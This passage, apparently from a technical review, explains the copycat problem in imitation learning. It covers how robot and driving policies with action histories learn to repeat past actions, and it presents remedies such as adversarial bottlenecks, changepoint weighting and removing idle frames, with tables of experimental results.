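As before, ordinary behavioural cloning selects the copycat. With an adversary that does not receive the current action, an empty embedding has the lowest total, but it is useless for driving. With the target-conditioned adversary, the embedding that contains the colour of the light has the lowest total, even though its predictions are less accurate than the copycat's.

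### The information bottleneck and the full objective

The adversary targets only the previous action, but a history can contain other misleading information. Wen and colleagues therefore added an information bottleneck, which penalises the encoder for all the information it passes on. Only information that improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty should remain. *BPP* (2026) describes the same problem of misleading histories in robots with long memories, which can pick up irrelevant patterns over time even without a record of past actions.

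The bottleneck works by adding noise. For each history, the encoder produces a list of means μₜ and a list of standard deviations σₜ. The decoder receives a random sample eₜ from the normal distributions that these define. A penalty increases as these distributions move away from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they all had exactly those values, the decoder would receive only noise, unrelated to what the robot had observed. To send useful information, the encoder must move the means for different histories apart or reduce the noise, and both increase the penalty.

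The complete objective is:

min over E and F, max over D: 𝔼[ℓ(F(eₜ), aₜ)] + λ KL(N(μₜ, σₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α ℓ(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ and aₜ₋₁ are the expert's current and previous actions, ℓ is the squared error, and 𝔼 is an average over samples of eₜ. Training averages the whole expression over the recorded steps. The first term is the ordinary behavioural cloning loss. In the second, N(μₜ, σₜ) is the distribution that the encoder produces, N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first is from the second. The third term is the adversary's error with a minus sign, so training D to maximise the whole expression makes its guesses more accurate, while training E to minimise it makes them less accurate. The weights λ and α set the strength of the bottleneck and the adversary, and Wen and colleagues used 0.001 and 2 in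 every task.

They trained the system in two stages. The first used the adversary without the bottleneck, updating the encoder and decoder and then the adversary on each small batch of examples. The second started from the resulting encoder, added the bottleneck and trained on the prediction loss and the KL penalty. After training, the robot runs only the encoder and decoder.

### Rewards in six tasks

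Wen and colleagues trained each method five times in each task from different random starting points. The table shows average reward per episode, where higher is better.

| Task | Single-frame policy | History policy | Adversary and bottleneck | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,090 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
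| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 688* | 812* | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |

(*In Humanoid, DAgger used 100,000 and 500,000 queries.)

Adding a history raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, although the gain in Hopper was well within the variation between runs. But in all six tasks, the policies with a history were more predictable than the expert, and the remedy improved on them. Comparing policies with and without a history, as Wang and colleagues had done, misses the harm from copying in tasks like Walker2d, where the second observation helped more than copying hurt.

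The remedy increased the reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d, where the robot now walked with both legs. But in every task, the policy trained with the remedy had a higher loss on held-out expert recordings than the plain history policy, so less overfitting cannot explain the gain.

The imitators also became less predictable in every task. This is better evidence that copying lowers reward than the six-point plot is, because it compares policies within the same task. In Reacher and Walker2d the imitators became less predictable than the expert, and an imitator that acted at random would do very well on the test, so it cannot serve as a score to maximise.

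DAgger does better than the remedy when an expert can answer enough queries. With 100 queries it roughly matched the remedy in most tasks, though it did much worse in Walker2d. With 1,000 it did better in every task, by a wide margin in Walker2d and Reacher. But in Humanoid, even 500,000 queries brought DAgger to only 16 per cent of the expert's reward. Something other than copying was probably limiting the Humanoid imitators. This further weakens the six-task correlation as evidence, because the correlation is negative only with Humanoid included.

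### Which parts helped

Wen and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. In Hopper, the bottleneck alone raised the reward from 293 to 473, the target-conditioned adversary alone raised it to 683, and the two together raised it to 1,086. When the adversary had no access to the current action, the full system scored only 322. This version did worse than the plain history policy in Ant and HalfCheetah, but did as well as the complete method in Walker2d.

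Wen and colleagues concluded that the target-conditioned adversary was the most important component. Their results support this for Hopper, Humanoid and Reacher. But in the other three tasks, the bottleneck alone did about as well as the adversary alone, scoring 2,030 against 1,970 in Ant, 962 against 929 in Walker2d and 1,260 each in HalfCheetah. The bottleneck has no information about which input is the previous action, so some of the improvement may come from a general limit on what the policy takes from its history.

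The researchers tested in Hopper whether adversarial training had removed information about the previous action from the embedding. They trained a new network to predict the previous action from the embedding and the current action. Its error was 0.00038 with the plain history policy's embedding and 0.00597 with the adversarially trained one. The latter was no better than the 0.00500 that a network achieved from the current action alone.

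One reviewer asked why the imitators did not use a recurrent network, whose limited memory might act as a natural bottleneck. Wen and colleagues tried one, and it performed about as well as the plain history policy in Hopper and HalfCheetah but far worse in Ant and Walker2d, where it scored −311 and 190 respectively.

### Later tests and camera images

Seo and colleagues tested the adversarial method again in 2023 on a public set of expert recordings for four of the six tasks, with histories of two and four observations. They scaled scores so that expert performance is 100. The method clearly beat plain behavioural cloning only in Walker2d, where it raised the score from 53.0 to 63.1 with two observations and from 63.2 to 81.9 with four. Scores rose slightly in HalfCheetah, fell in Ant with both histories, and fell in Hopper from 47.7 to 36.9 with four observations.

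In Hopper with four observations, Seo and colleagues found that adversarial training had not reduced the policy's dependence on the previous action, and they attributed this to the adversary. The encoder is trained against one particular network, so if that network predicts poorly, the embedding appears free of the previous action while still containing it. An adversary trained on squared error also learns to predict only an average, so it can miss more complicated traces. Their finding conflicts with Wen and colleagues' check in the same task, but the two studies used different recordings, history lengths and measures.

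Reviewers of the 2020 paper also doubted how far the results would carry over. The simulations were deterministic, the experts were unusually clean, and the tasks were partially observable only because Wen and colleagues had removed the velocities. Wen and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that the method had not yet produced a significant improvement with images.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, a 2021 follow-up by Wen and colleagues, confirmed this by adapting the earlier method to camera images, with larger networks and new settings, and comparing it with plain history policies. The earlier method earned about the same reward as the plain policy in Hopper (735 against 740) but less in Walker2d (534 against 614) and HalfCheetah (270 against 615). In dense traffic in CARLA, it completed 35.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 33.0 per cent for the plain history policy and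 42.7 per cent for a single-frame policy that also received the car's speed. The paper's own method leaves the history intact and changes how much each recorded moment counts in training. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) returns to limiting what an imitator takes from past images.

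## How rare changes and smooth motion in expert actions favour copying

The 2020 hypothesis that strongly correlated expert actions encourage copying did not include a threshold. Wen and colleagues proposed one in 2021 in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*.

### The changepoint inequality

Take the copycat policy that predicts the expert's actions from earlier ones as accurately as possible. At most steps it is almost exactly right. The steps where it predicts badly are the changepoints, and ε stands for their share of all N steps. For simplicity, Wen and colleagues assume a squared error of 1 at every changepoint, which makes the error at all other steps negligible. The copycat's mean squared error is then

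(1/N) × (εN × 1 + (1 − ε)N × 0) = ε

Its competitor is the policy that would earn the highest reward of all those the network can represent. This policy usually has some error on the demonstrations too. The expert's actions may be noisy, the network may be unable to represent the expert's rule exactly, and the loss does not measure reward. If its mean squared error is E, training prefers the copycat when

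E > ε

For the car at the traffic light, ε was 0.01, and E was 0.02 for the imitator that sometimes misread the light. The inequality is more likely to hold when changes are rarer, which lowers ε, or when the task is harder, which raises E, for instance when the imitator works from camera images instead of a few measurements.

The argument also depends on training being able to find the copycat easily, which Wen and colleagues consider likely because copying is a simple function. There must also be enough data to prevent overfitting, so that the same comparison holds on new recordings.

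The assumption that every changepoint adds an error of 1 ignores the size of the expert's jumps, which can matter a lot. If the jumps differ in size, the copycat's mean squared error is the share of changepoints times their average squared size. Missing a steering correction of 0.1 adds a squared error of only 0.01, so missing a hundred such corrections adds as much error as missing one switch of size 1 from brake to throttle.

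Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, because it compares only two policies. A third policy might have a lower error than the copycat and also act better, in which case training would not favour the copycat, even with E above ε.

### A switch every twenty seconds

In an invented example, a driver switches between brake (0) and throttle (1) once every 20 seconds. An imitator detects every reason to switch, but acts on average 0.4 seconds earlier or later than the driver. It would still drive well, but it disagrees with the recording for 0.4 seconds out of every 20, an error of 2 per cent. The copycat is wrong for only one time step per switch, however short that step is.

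| Steps per second | Steps between switches | Copycat's error | Imitator's error | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 2% | imitator |
| 2.5 | 50 | 2% | 2% | equal |
| 10 | 200 | 0.5% | 2% | copycat |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | copycat |

Recording at a higher rate shrinks the copycat's error towards zero. The imitator's error stays the same because it depends on how far off its timing is in seconds, not in steps. Muller and colleagues' truck network made harmless timing errors of this kind.

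Recording at one step a second has drawbacks, though. The example assumes that the imitator's error does not change, but a lower rate gives the imitator fewer training examples and lets the scene change more between observations. A car that decides once a second can also react up to a second late.

In the same example, a third policy might use both the light and the driver's previous action. Suppose that, at ten steps a second, the imitator misreads the light at random in 2 per cent of frames. The driver was braking, and the light now looks green. The probability that the light changed at this step and the imitator read it correctly is 0.005 × 0.98, or 0.0049. The probability that the light is still red and the imitator misread it is 0.995 × 0.02, or 0.0199. The chance that the driver is now pressing the throttle is therefore about 20 per cent.

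To minimise squared error, the imitator should output that probability, 0.2. Its average error is then about 0.4 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the copycat and 2 per cent for relying on the light alone. But it responds to a green light with only a fifth of full throttle. If it had to choose between brake and throttle, it would do best to brake, as the copycat does. It should follow the light rather than repeat the previous action only if switches are more common than misreadings, which is the changepoint inequality again.

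### Errors at changepoints in the driving simulator

Wen and colleagues compared single-frame and history policies at changepoints in the CARLA driving simulator. They defined changepoints as the 10% of steps with the highest action prediction error. The table shows each policy's average loss on held-out recordings, multiplied by 100.

| Car's speed | Policy | All steps | Changepoints | Other steps |
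|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | single-frame | 1.46 | 4.22 | 1.16 |
| given | history | 1.40 | 4.81 | 1.02 |
| withheld | single-frame | 4.99 | 11.06 | 4.32 |
| withheld | history | 2.06 | 7.59 | 1.44 |

When both policies received the car's speed, the history policy did worse at changepoints and better everywhere else. Its overall loss was lower because the other steps are nine times as common as changepoints, but it completed fewer routes. We would expect this if the history policy had learned to rely more on copying past actions and less on the scene.

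When neither policy received the speed, the history policy had the lower loss at every kind of step, since a single image does not show how fast the car is going. It also completed more episodes, 25.7 per cent against 9.2 per cent. When Wen and colleagues gave changepoints more weight in training, the policy drove better still and even had a lower ordinary training loss, 1.67 against 2.17.

The inequality cannot explain this last result, because the better driver had the lower ordinary loss and ordinary training still did not produce it. Wen and colleagues suspect that training can settle on a shortcut because the shortcut is easy to learn. If so, training can produce a policy that copies even when another policy has a lower loss.

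### Jumps, noise and rhythm

The changepoint argument fits experts who hold one action for a long time and then jump to another, as with a brake and throttle. The best way to copy such an expert is to repeat the last action, which is wrong only at the few, easily identified steps where the action changes.

Other experts never hold an action still. A driver on a rough road, for example, makes small, irregular steering movements at every moment. Suppose that such actions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the correlation between one action and the next is r. A copycat that predicts c times the previous action has an expected squared error of

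1 − 2cr + c²

which is smallest when c equals r, giving 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.95, the error is about 0.10, a tenth of what the copycat would get by always predicting the mean. With a correlation of 0.99, it is 0.02. This error is spread over all the steps, so a search for abrupt changes might find none, even though copying predicts the expert very well.

The sampling rate also matters. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each tenth of a second, a value of 0.95 between actions a tenth of a second apart becomes 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, between actions a second apart, and the copycat's error rises from 0.10 to 0.64. Correlation alone does not make copying harmful. A long bend also produces correlated steering, which a good imitator can reproduce by watching the road. Correlated mistakes by the expert raise a separate statistical problem.

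Regular motion is different again, because the action can change at every step and still be perfectly predictable. If a leg swings back and forth as a sine wave that advances by an angle ω at each step, then

aₜ = 2 cos(ω) aₜ₋₁ − aₜ₋₂

This equation holds for any size of swing and any starting point, so a copycat that uses two past actions makes no error. For one swing per second and ten steps per second, 2 cos(ω) is about 1.62. A copycat that only repeated the previous action would have a mean squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.5 for always predicting the mean. A test for copying that looked only for repeated actions would therefore miss more than a third of the swing's predictable variance. The predictability ratio can detect this missed part because its network receives nine past actions.

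Many demonstrations combine smooth motion with rare changes. A robot arm reaching for a cup may follow a smooth curve, pause above the handle and then close its gripper abruptly. Copying the previous action predicts almost the whole recording but misses the moment the gripper starts to close, which the grasp depends on.

### Experiments with sampling rate and speed

A direct test would record one expert at several rates, train a history policy on each version and measure how much each policy copies. No such test appears to exist. The evidence linking smooth demonstrations to copying in history policies comes mainly from comparisons between tasks, such as the 2020 comparison of six simulated robots. These tasks also differ in many other ways. A few experiments have varied the rate or speed on a fixed task, but they did not measure copying from past observations.

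The closest experiment is in *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small network to draw the smooth curve through four random points. At each step, the network predicted which of 256 bins the curve's value fell in, using the four points and the bins from earlier steps. The team then sampled the same curves at rates from 25 to 800 steps per curve.

The predictions were accurate at low sampling rates. As the rate rose, the error increased steeply until the network just repeated the first value. The curves had not changed, so the sampling rate must have caused the failure.

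Pertsch and colleagues attribute this to how little information each new value adds to the one before. A curve that rises once through all 256 bins moves about ten bins per step over 25 steps. Over 800 steps, about two out of three values are the same as the previous one. The network can therefore predict most values by copying the previous one, so training gives it only a weak signal for learning how the four points determine the curve.

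The network copied from the sequence it was generating rather than from a history of observations. The problem is similar, though, because the network receives the correct earlier values in training but has to rely on its own in use. The four points determine the curve completely, so a solution without copying could have been almost perfect at every rate. As in CARLA without the speed reading, a better solution existed, but training did not find it.

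Pertsch and colleagues removed the problem by having the network represent the curve with the discrete cosine transform, which describes a curve as a sum of waves and is also used in JPEG image compression. A few numbers then capture the overall shape, and neighbouring numbers no longer repeat each other. The error stayed low at every sampling rate.

They suggest that the same effect explains why OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, learned well from two datasets with low control rates but struggled with DROID, which has a higher rate. *OpenVLA* (2024) confirms that its developers dropped DROID for the last third of training because progress was slow. But the datasets differ in much more than their control rate, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with curves.

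For robot policies, the effect of the action rate seems to depend on the type of model. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) compares policies trained on 15 and 60 actions a second. The higher rate improved a diffusion policy but made learning harder for two other models, whose movements became jerky. The study measured jerkiness and deviation from the intended path but not copying, and jerky movement would be surprising in a policy that repeats itself.

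Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, varied the speed of the task. A simulated humanoid had to pick up a small parcel, turn it and insert it into a holder. A scripted expert demonstrated this at speeds from half to double the normal pace, while the path and holder stayed the same. They then tested the expert and several imitators, with 100 episodes at each speed.

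| Policy | Normal speed | 1.5 times | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| Best imitator | 100% | 91% | 53% |

At half speed, the best imitator also did 16 percentage points worse than the expert. Two other imitators, which differed from it only in their random starting parameters, reached just 70 and 62 per cent at normal speed.

Copying could explain why the imitators cope badly with changes of speed, but this experiment does not establish that. The imitators received their previous action as an input, which makes copying possible, but Enwerem and colleagues did not measure it. Each imitator also trained on all the speeds together, so the experiment cannot show whether slower demonstrations encourage copying. Faster movement also changes the forces on the parcel. Of the best imitator's 47 failures at double speed, 35 were misaligned insertions, which could have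 several causes.

### Why a copier stays at rest

The effect of copying is most visible when the machine is standing still. If a copycat's past actions were all "do nothing", its next action will be too, so rest is a fixed point. A copycat that repeats its last action keeps doing whatever it started with, whether that is resting or running at full throttle. One that multiplies its last action by 0.95 halves the action about every 14 steps and gradually comes to rest. The sine-wave rule keeps a swinging leg swinging, but it outputs zero if the last two actions were zero.

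Some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving, and in 2021 Wen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in ToyCar, a very simple simulation of a car on a straight road with one traffic light. The history policy sometimes stopped for no apparent reason and never restarted. It still completed 95.1 per cent of runs, compared with 97.2 per cent for a single-frame policy, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

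A robot can also get stuck without copying its previous actions. If it stands still in a scene where nothing else moves, its camera image stays the same. A policy with no randomness returns the same action for the same input, so if that action is to stay put, the robot will stay put indefinitely. This can happen with single-frame policies too, so a frozen robot is not proof of the copycat problem.

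### Pauses in human demonstrations

People who operate robots by remote control often pause, for example to line up a grasp. If an operator waits two seconds before grasping and the system records 50 actions a second, the recording contains 100 steps labelled "stay", followed by a single step labelled "move" with an almost identical image.

A single-frame policy would learn that "stay" is right about 99 per cent of the time here. If it always chose the most probable action, it would never move. If it sampled from the learned probabilities, it would wait about two seconds on average and then continue. A history policy could do better by learning how long the pause should last, if its history was long enough. But it could also learn that a robot that has not moved recently should not move now.

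In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in real robots. Demonstrations recorded by remote control often contain what they call "idle actions", stretches in which the commanded position stays the same or the velocity is close to zero. Some tasks, such as pouring a liquid, need these pauses. The researchers found that policies that predict one action at a time easily overfit to them. Two earlier kinds of policy, one of them recurrent, often got stuck unless the researchers removed the idle actions from the training data.

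Chi and colleagues' own policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before taking a new observation, which can take it past a pause. Carrying out too many makes it slow to react, and eight steps worked best in most of their tasks. Stalls can also have other causes. When a robot had to push a T-shaped block into place and then move away, the recurrent policy got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 trials. They attribute most failures at this point to uncertainty about when to move on to the next stage.

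Removing the pauses is now a common step in preparing data. When OpenVLA's developers adapted it to LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, they deleted every "no-op", an action that barely moves the arm and leaves the gripper as it is. They found this crucial because otherwise the model learned to imitate the no-ops and froze indefinitely in certain positions. It had learned to associate certain images with staying still. It could not have been copying its own past actions, because it receives only the current image.

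The developers saw the same behaviour in RT-2-X, a proprietary robot model whose training data had not gone through this filter. Its most probable action was often to do nothing, while its second most probable action was often a real movement. They therefore always used the second, which greatly improved the model's performance. Using the second only when the first was to do nothing worked less well, perhaps because the extra computation briefly interrupted the movement.

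*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a model to play the video game Minecraft by imitating human players. The players pressed no key and did not move the mouse in 35 per cent of frames. Early versions of the model exaggerated these pauses, often doing nothing in more than 95 per cent of frames. The paper compares how many of these idle frames to remove from the training data.

The researchers tried removing all idle frames, only those in runs of three or more, and only those in runs of 21 or more. Removing idle frames generally helped the model craft more items, and removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two settings. They trained each version only once, so the small differences between settings may be due to chance. The overall improvement gives better evidence that pauses in the data cause the model to idle, because the researchers changed the pauses and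 kept the task the same.

The model could also idle after training on data with no idle frames. One version decided whether to press each key independently. If players always press exactly one of two keys, each half of the time, such a model will press neither in a quarter of cases. The independent version idled far more often than one that chose combinations of keys, so some idling comes from how a model represents actions rather than from imitating pauses.

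In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) trained policies on human demonstrations of nine simulated two-armed tasks, such as placing a glass on a rack, and ran 1,000 trials of each task. In 84.9 per cent of the failed trials, the robot idled, meaning that it almost stopped moving for a period. During these periods, the policy's possible actions varied much less than at other times, which suggests that it was repeating the same ineffective action rather than switching between alternatives.

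When the researchers removed small movements from the training data and had the policy carry out 40 actions at a time instead of 20, only 3.5 per cent of failures contained idling. But this often lowered the overall success rate, even after extensive tuning. People tend to slow down when a task requires precision, so deleting small movements can remove the most careful part of a demonstration. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result does not show how much of the reduction in idling came from the filtering.

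They then left the pauses in the data and, whenever the robot idled, moved its arms part of the way back towards their starting position before the policy took over again. The success rate rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the simulated tasks. With a real robot hand that had to plug in a connector, it rose by 15 to 35 points, although each result comes from only 20 trials. A small push was often enough, which fits the idea that the robot was stuck at a fixed point but could still do the task.

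The connector task also shows that a policy can idle even when its training data contain no pauses. The policy learned from a simulated expert that had been trained by reinforcement learning and did not pause, yet 90 per cent of the policy's failures contained idling. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences between simulation and reality caused the idling, or that the robot's sensors could not distinguish between similar situations.

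Filtering out every pause may also cause a problem, because the imitator then sees no examples of standing still on purpose. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six models that take written instructions, each adapted to LIBERO. Given an empty instruction, all six started moving in all 200 episodes. Five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5 to 94 per cent of episodes.

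Jang and colleagues did not compare filtered with unfiltered data, so the missing pauses are only one possible cause. Another is that every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed it, so the data contain no examples of the robot waiting for an instruction. The team next replaced 15 per cent of the training instructions with empty, irrelevant or random text and made standing still the correct action for these. None of the models from three training runs completed a task without a proper instruction, but only one reliably kept its arm in place.

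## Training harder on the moments when the expert changes action, 2021–2026

According to the changepoint inequality, copying pays off when the expert rarely changes action. Wen and colleagues could not make a recorded expert change more often, but they could make each change count for more in training. Their 2021 method has four steps:

1. Train a small two-layer network ψ to predict each of the expert's actions from the earlier ones. This network is a copycat policy, because it receives no images.
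2. Compute its squared error at every recorded step. This is the action prediction error, APEₜ = (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)².
3. Turn the error into a weight wₜ, which is larger where the copycat did badly.
4. Train the history policy π to minimise Σₜ wₜ (π(hₜ) − aₜ)², where hₜ is the history of observations up to step t.

Wen and colleagues tried two ways of setting the weights. The step function gives a weight of 5 to the tenth of steps with the highest error, which therefore carry 36 per cent of the total weight, and a weight of 1 to the rest. The softmax function gives each step a weight that grows exponentially with its error, without a threshold. The weights are relative to the other steps in the same training batch, and a setting called the temperature controls how steeply they grow.

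The copycat network takes only actions as input, so computing the weights took less than 15 minutes even for the largest dataset. With little data, the copycat might memorise the recordings and make no errors at the changepoints, so Wen and colleagues suggest training it on one part of the data and measuring its errors on another. The policy keeps the same design and runs just as fast.

### What a weight of five does

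On the 100-step traffic-light recording, the copycat makes one error, at step 61, and the imitator that watches the light makes two, at other steps. Giving step 61 a weight of 5 raises the copycat's total error from 1 to 5 and leaves the other imitator's at 2, so training now selects the one that watches the light.

The weights also affect a policy that uses both the light and the previous action. In the earlier example, the best such policy applied only 20 per cent throttle when the light seemed to turn green, because a misread red light (probability 0.0199) was more likely than a real change (0.0049). Weighting real changes by 5 raises 0.0049 to 0.0245 and the best output to 55 per cent.

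The policy learns to act as if the expert changed action five times as often. It starts more readily on green, but also presses the throttle harder when it mistakes red for green. With a weight of 50, it would use 92 per cent of full throttle in both cases.

### Driving with and without a speed reading

Wen and colleagues tested the method on NoCrash's dense traffic. The history policies received the current observation and the six before it. Every policy also learned to predict speed, Codevilla and colleagues' earlier remedy, so the comparison shows what the weights add to it. Wen and colleagues trained three networks for each method and tested each network three times on 100 episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes completed.

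| Policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| History | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| History, keyframe weights | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| History, dropout of past frames | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| History, adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 |
| DAgger, 120,000 expert labels | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| History, generic changepoint weights | 28.7 | 20.0 |
| History, action-frequency weights | 20.3 | 14.7 |
| History, boosting | 3.0 | 10.0 |

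When the policies received the car's speed, adding a history lowered their scores by about ten percentage points, and weighting made up the loss. But the weighted policy did not clearly beat the single-frame policy, whose results varied by 8.7 points between runs. Wen and colleagues think the history added little useful information once the policies had the speed. Most of the recordings come from light traffic, where the car's own speed may be the main information missing from a single image.

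Without the speed as an input, the policies needed past observations. The single-frame policy now had 85 collisions per 100 episodes. The history policy did much better, and the weights added another 11 points and reduced its collisions from 61 to 45. A test that supplies the speed therefore shows only the harm of using a history, because the history then adds little useful information.

DAgger did worse than the weighted policy in both settings, despite using 120,000 expert labels. When given the speed, DAgger's cars averaged 18.5 kilometres an hour, compared with 14.9 for the weighted policy, but they had 60 collisions compared with 43.

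### Why other weights did worse

Three other ways of weighting the recordings did worse than using no weights. One used a general statistical method for finding changes in a series of measurements, which is not designed to find the steps where copying fails.

The action-frequency method sorted the expert's actions into six groups and gave rare groups more weight, but a rare action is not necessarily a change of action. On the traffic-light recording, with 60 braking steps and 40 throttle steps, it would give each throttle step a weight of 2.5 and each braking step 1.67. The copycat's error would rise only from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent after weighting, still below the 2.1 per cent of the imitator that misreads two frames. Most of the extra weight goes to steps where the driver is already holding the throttle down, which copying predicts perfectly.

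Boosting repeatedly trains a policy and gives more weight to the steps it gets wrong. It had the worst results, and its cars averaged less than two kilometres an hour when the policy received their speed as an input. A policy's largest errors may come from noise or ambiguous scenes as well as from copying, and boosting would keep adding weight to those errors too.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found the same weakness in frequency weights while training a successor to TransFuser. The network chose among eight target speeds, and the usual weighting gave little weight to the most common one, zero. Removing the weights raised the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, from 82 to 85. They explain that a target speed of zero covers both long waits at red lights and braking for a pedestrian,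 so reducing the weight on waiting also reduces it on braking.

They then kept every frame in which the target speed or the planned path differed noticeably from the frame before, plus 14 per cent of the rest. This removed about half the data, and the score on a harder public benchmark rose slightly, from 5.2 to 5.6. Their filter in effect selects the frames where a copycat that repeats the last target would be wrong. They did not measure copying, though, so the result shows only that the steady frames were largely redundant.

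### Errors at changepoints and elsewhere

The keyframe weights changed the policy's errors at the intended moments, when the expert changes action. The table gives the average loss on held-out driving recordings, multiplied by 100, with all steps weighted equally.

| Car's speed | Policy | All steps | Changepoints | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | history | 1.40 | 4.81 | 1.02 |
| given | history, keyframe weights | 1.54 | 3.73 | 1.29 |
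| withheld | history | 2.06 | 7.59 | 1.44 |
| withheld | history, keyframe weights | 1.49 | 4.13 | 1.20 |

When given the speed, the weighted policy had a 22 per cent lower loss at changepoints but a 27 per cent higher loss elsewhere. Its overall loss was higher, but its episode completion rate was ten percentage points higher too.

The expert in CARLA is a program, so Wen and colleagues could also compute what it would have done in the situations the imitators reached. The weights reduced the average error in those situations from 0.11 to 0.07 when the imitators were given the speed, and from 0.40 to 0.16 when they were not. This is better evidence than the loss on recordings, because it covers the distribution shift that the imitator's own driving creates.

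The weighted policies were also less predictable from their past actions. With the speed withheld, weighting lowered the predictability ratio from 2.2 to 1.2, close to the expert's level of 1. In ToyCar, the weighted policy no longer stopped needlessly, although its success rate of 97.8 per cent was barely above the single-frame policy's.

### Simulated robots

Wen and colleagues also tested the weights on three of the walking and running robots from their 2020 paper. The history policies now received two camera images instead of joint positions. The table shows average reward.

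| Task | Single-frame | History | Step weights | Softmax weights | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 601 | 740 | 905 | 951 | 745 | 1,034 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 615 | 470 | 819 | 936 | 822 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 614 | 654 | 769 | 598 | 699 |

Softmax weights improved on the plain history policy by 25 to 33 per cent in all three tasks. Step weights lowered the average score in HalfCheetah, where their results varied widely between runs. Each figure comes from only three trained networks, and DAgger scored lower in HalfCheetah with ten times as many queries, which suggests that chance could have a large effect on the scores.

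The measured reduction in copying does not clearly explain all of these gains. In HalfCheetah, the predictability ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.1, which is consistent with the weights reducing copying. In Walker2d, it fell only from 3.3 to 2.9, although reward rose by a quarter. Either the weights helped there in some other way, or the ratio does not capture the full reduction in copying.

With joint positions as input, the weights did not consistently outperform the 2020 adversary. They scored higher in Walker2d (1,460 against 1,296) but lower in HalfCheetah (1,023 against 1,250) and much lower in Hopper (641 against 1,086). Their main advantage is that they still help with camera images, where the adversary had little effect or lowered performance.

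### Weights that are too steep, and noise

The policy keeps copying previous actions if the weights are nearly equal across steps, but it learns too little from ordinary steps if the weights differ too much. In the latter case, some of Wen and colleagues' cars failed to stay in their lane. They tried several settings and kept the one that earned the most reward in the simulator. Training requires only recordings, but choosing the weights this way requires running the policy where it can act safely.

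Performance was not very sensitive to the weight or temperature near the best settings. In CARLA, the success rate was 43.4 per cent with a weight of 5, 41.9 per cent with 4 and 41.3 per cent with 6. In Walker2d, temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gave rewards of 765, 769 and 724.

Wen and colleagues thought noisy demonstrations were a potential problem worth studying, though they did not encounter it. If an operator's hand slips, the copycat cannot predict the sudden movement, so the method treats the slip as a changepoint and trains harder on it. The action prediction error cannot distinguish a mistake from a response to the scene, because ψ does not take the scene as input.

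### Weighting frames in later robot policies

Researchers have since used similar weights for drones and robot arms. In *FrameSkip*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot actions, mostly on a fifth of the recorded frames. They chose frames by how much the action changed, how much the image changed relative to the action, and how far the task had progressed. They also kept every frame where the gripper opened or closed. After every five batches of selected frames, the model trained on one batch from the full recordings.

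Average success on three sets of simulated tasks rose from 66.5 to 76.2 per cent. Using a random fifth of the frames gave 66.8 per cent, so using fewer frames did not help by itself. Choosing frames only by changes in action gave 69.5 per cent, and adding the visual measure raised this to 73.7. Changes in the expert's action explain only part of the benefit. A frame can matter because an object has started to move, even if the robot's command has hardly changed.

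In *KEMO*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for moments when a robot's arms slowed down and the scene had changed, and gave the nearby steps more weight in training. Their policy also used these keyframes as its memory. On a task of covering three blocks with cups and uncovering them in reverse order, the policy succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the weighting and 3 of 12 without it. The difference is large, but it comes from one task and few trials.

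Weighting some frames more heavily can only emphasise behaviour that the demonstrations already contain. *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks such as putting a cap on a pen, in which skilled operators spend only a small part of the recording on the final alignment. Training more often on frames around key moments raised success on six real tasks from 44.4 to 48.9 per cent (40 to 44 of 90 trials). New demonstrations in which the operator slowed down near contact, made small corrections and sometimes recovered from a poor approach raised it to 56.7 per cent.

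To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues adjusted the weights until alignment counted nearly as much in the original recordings as in the slower ones, equivalent to 88 frames per demonstration compared with 95. The slower demonstrations still worked better. They covered more positions around the target, so the policy could learn how to recover from a misalignment, which it cannot learn through reweighting if the recordings contain no examples.

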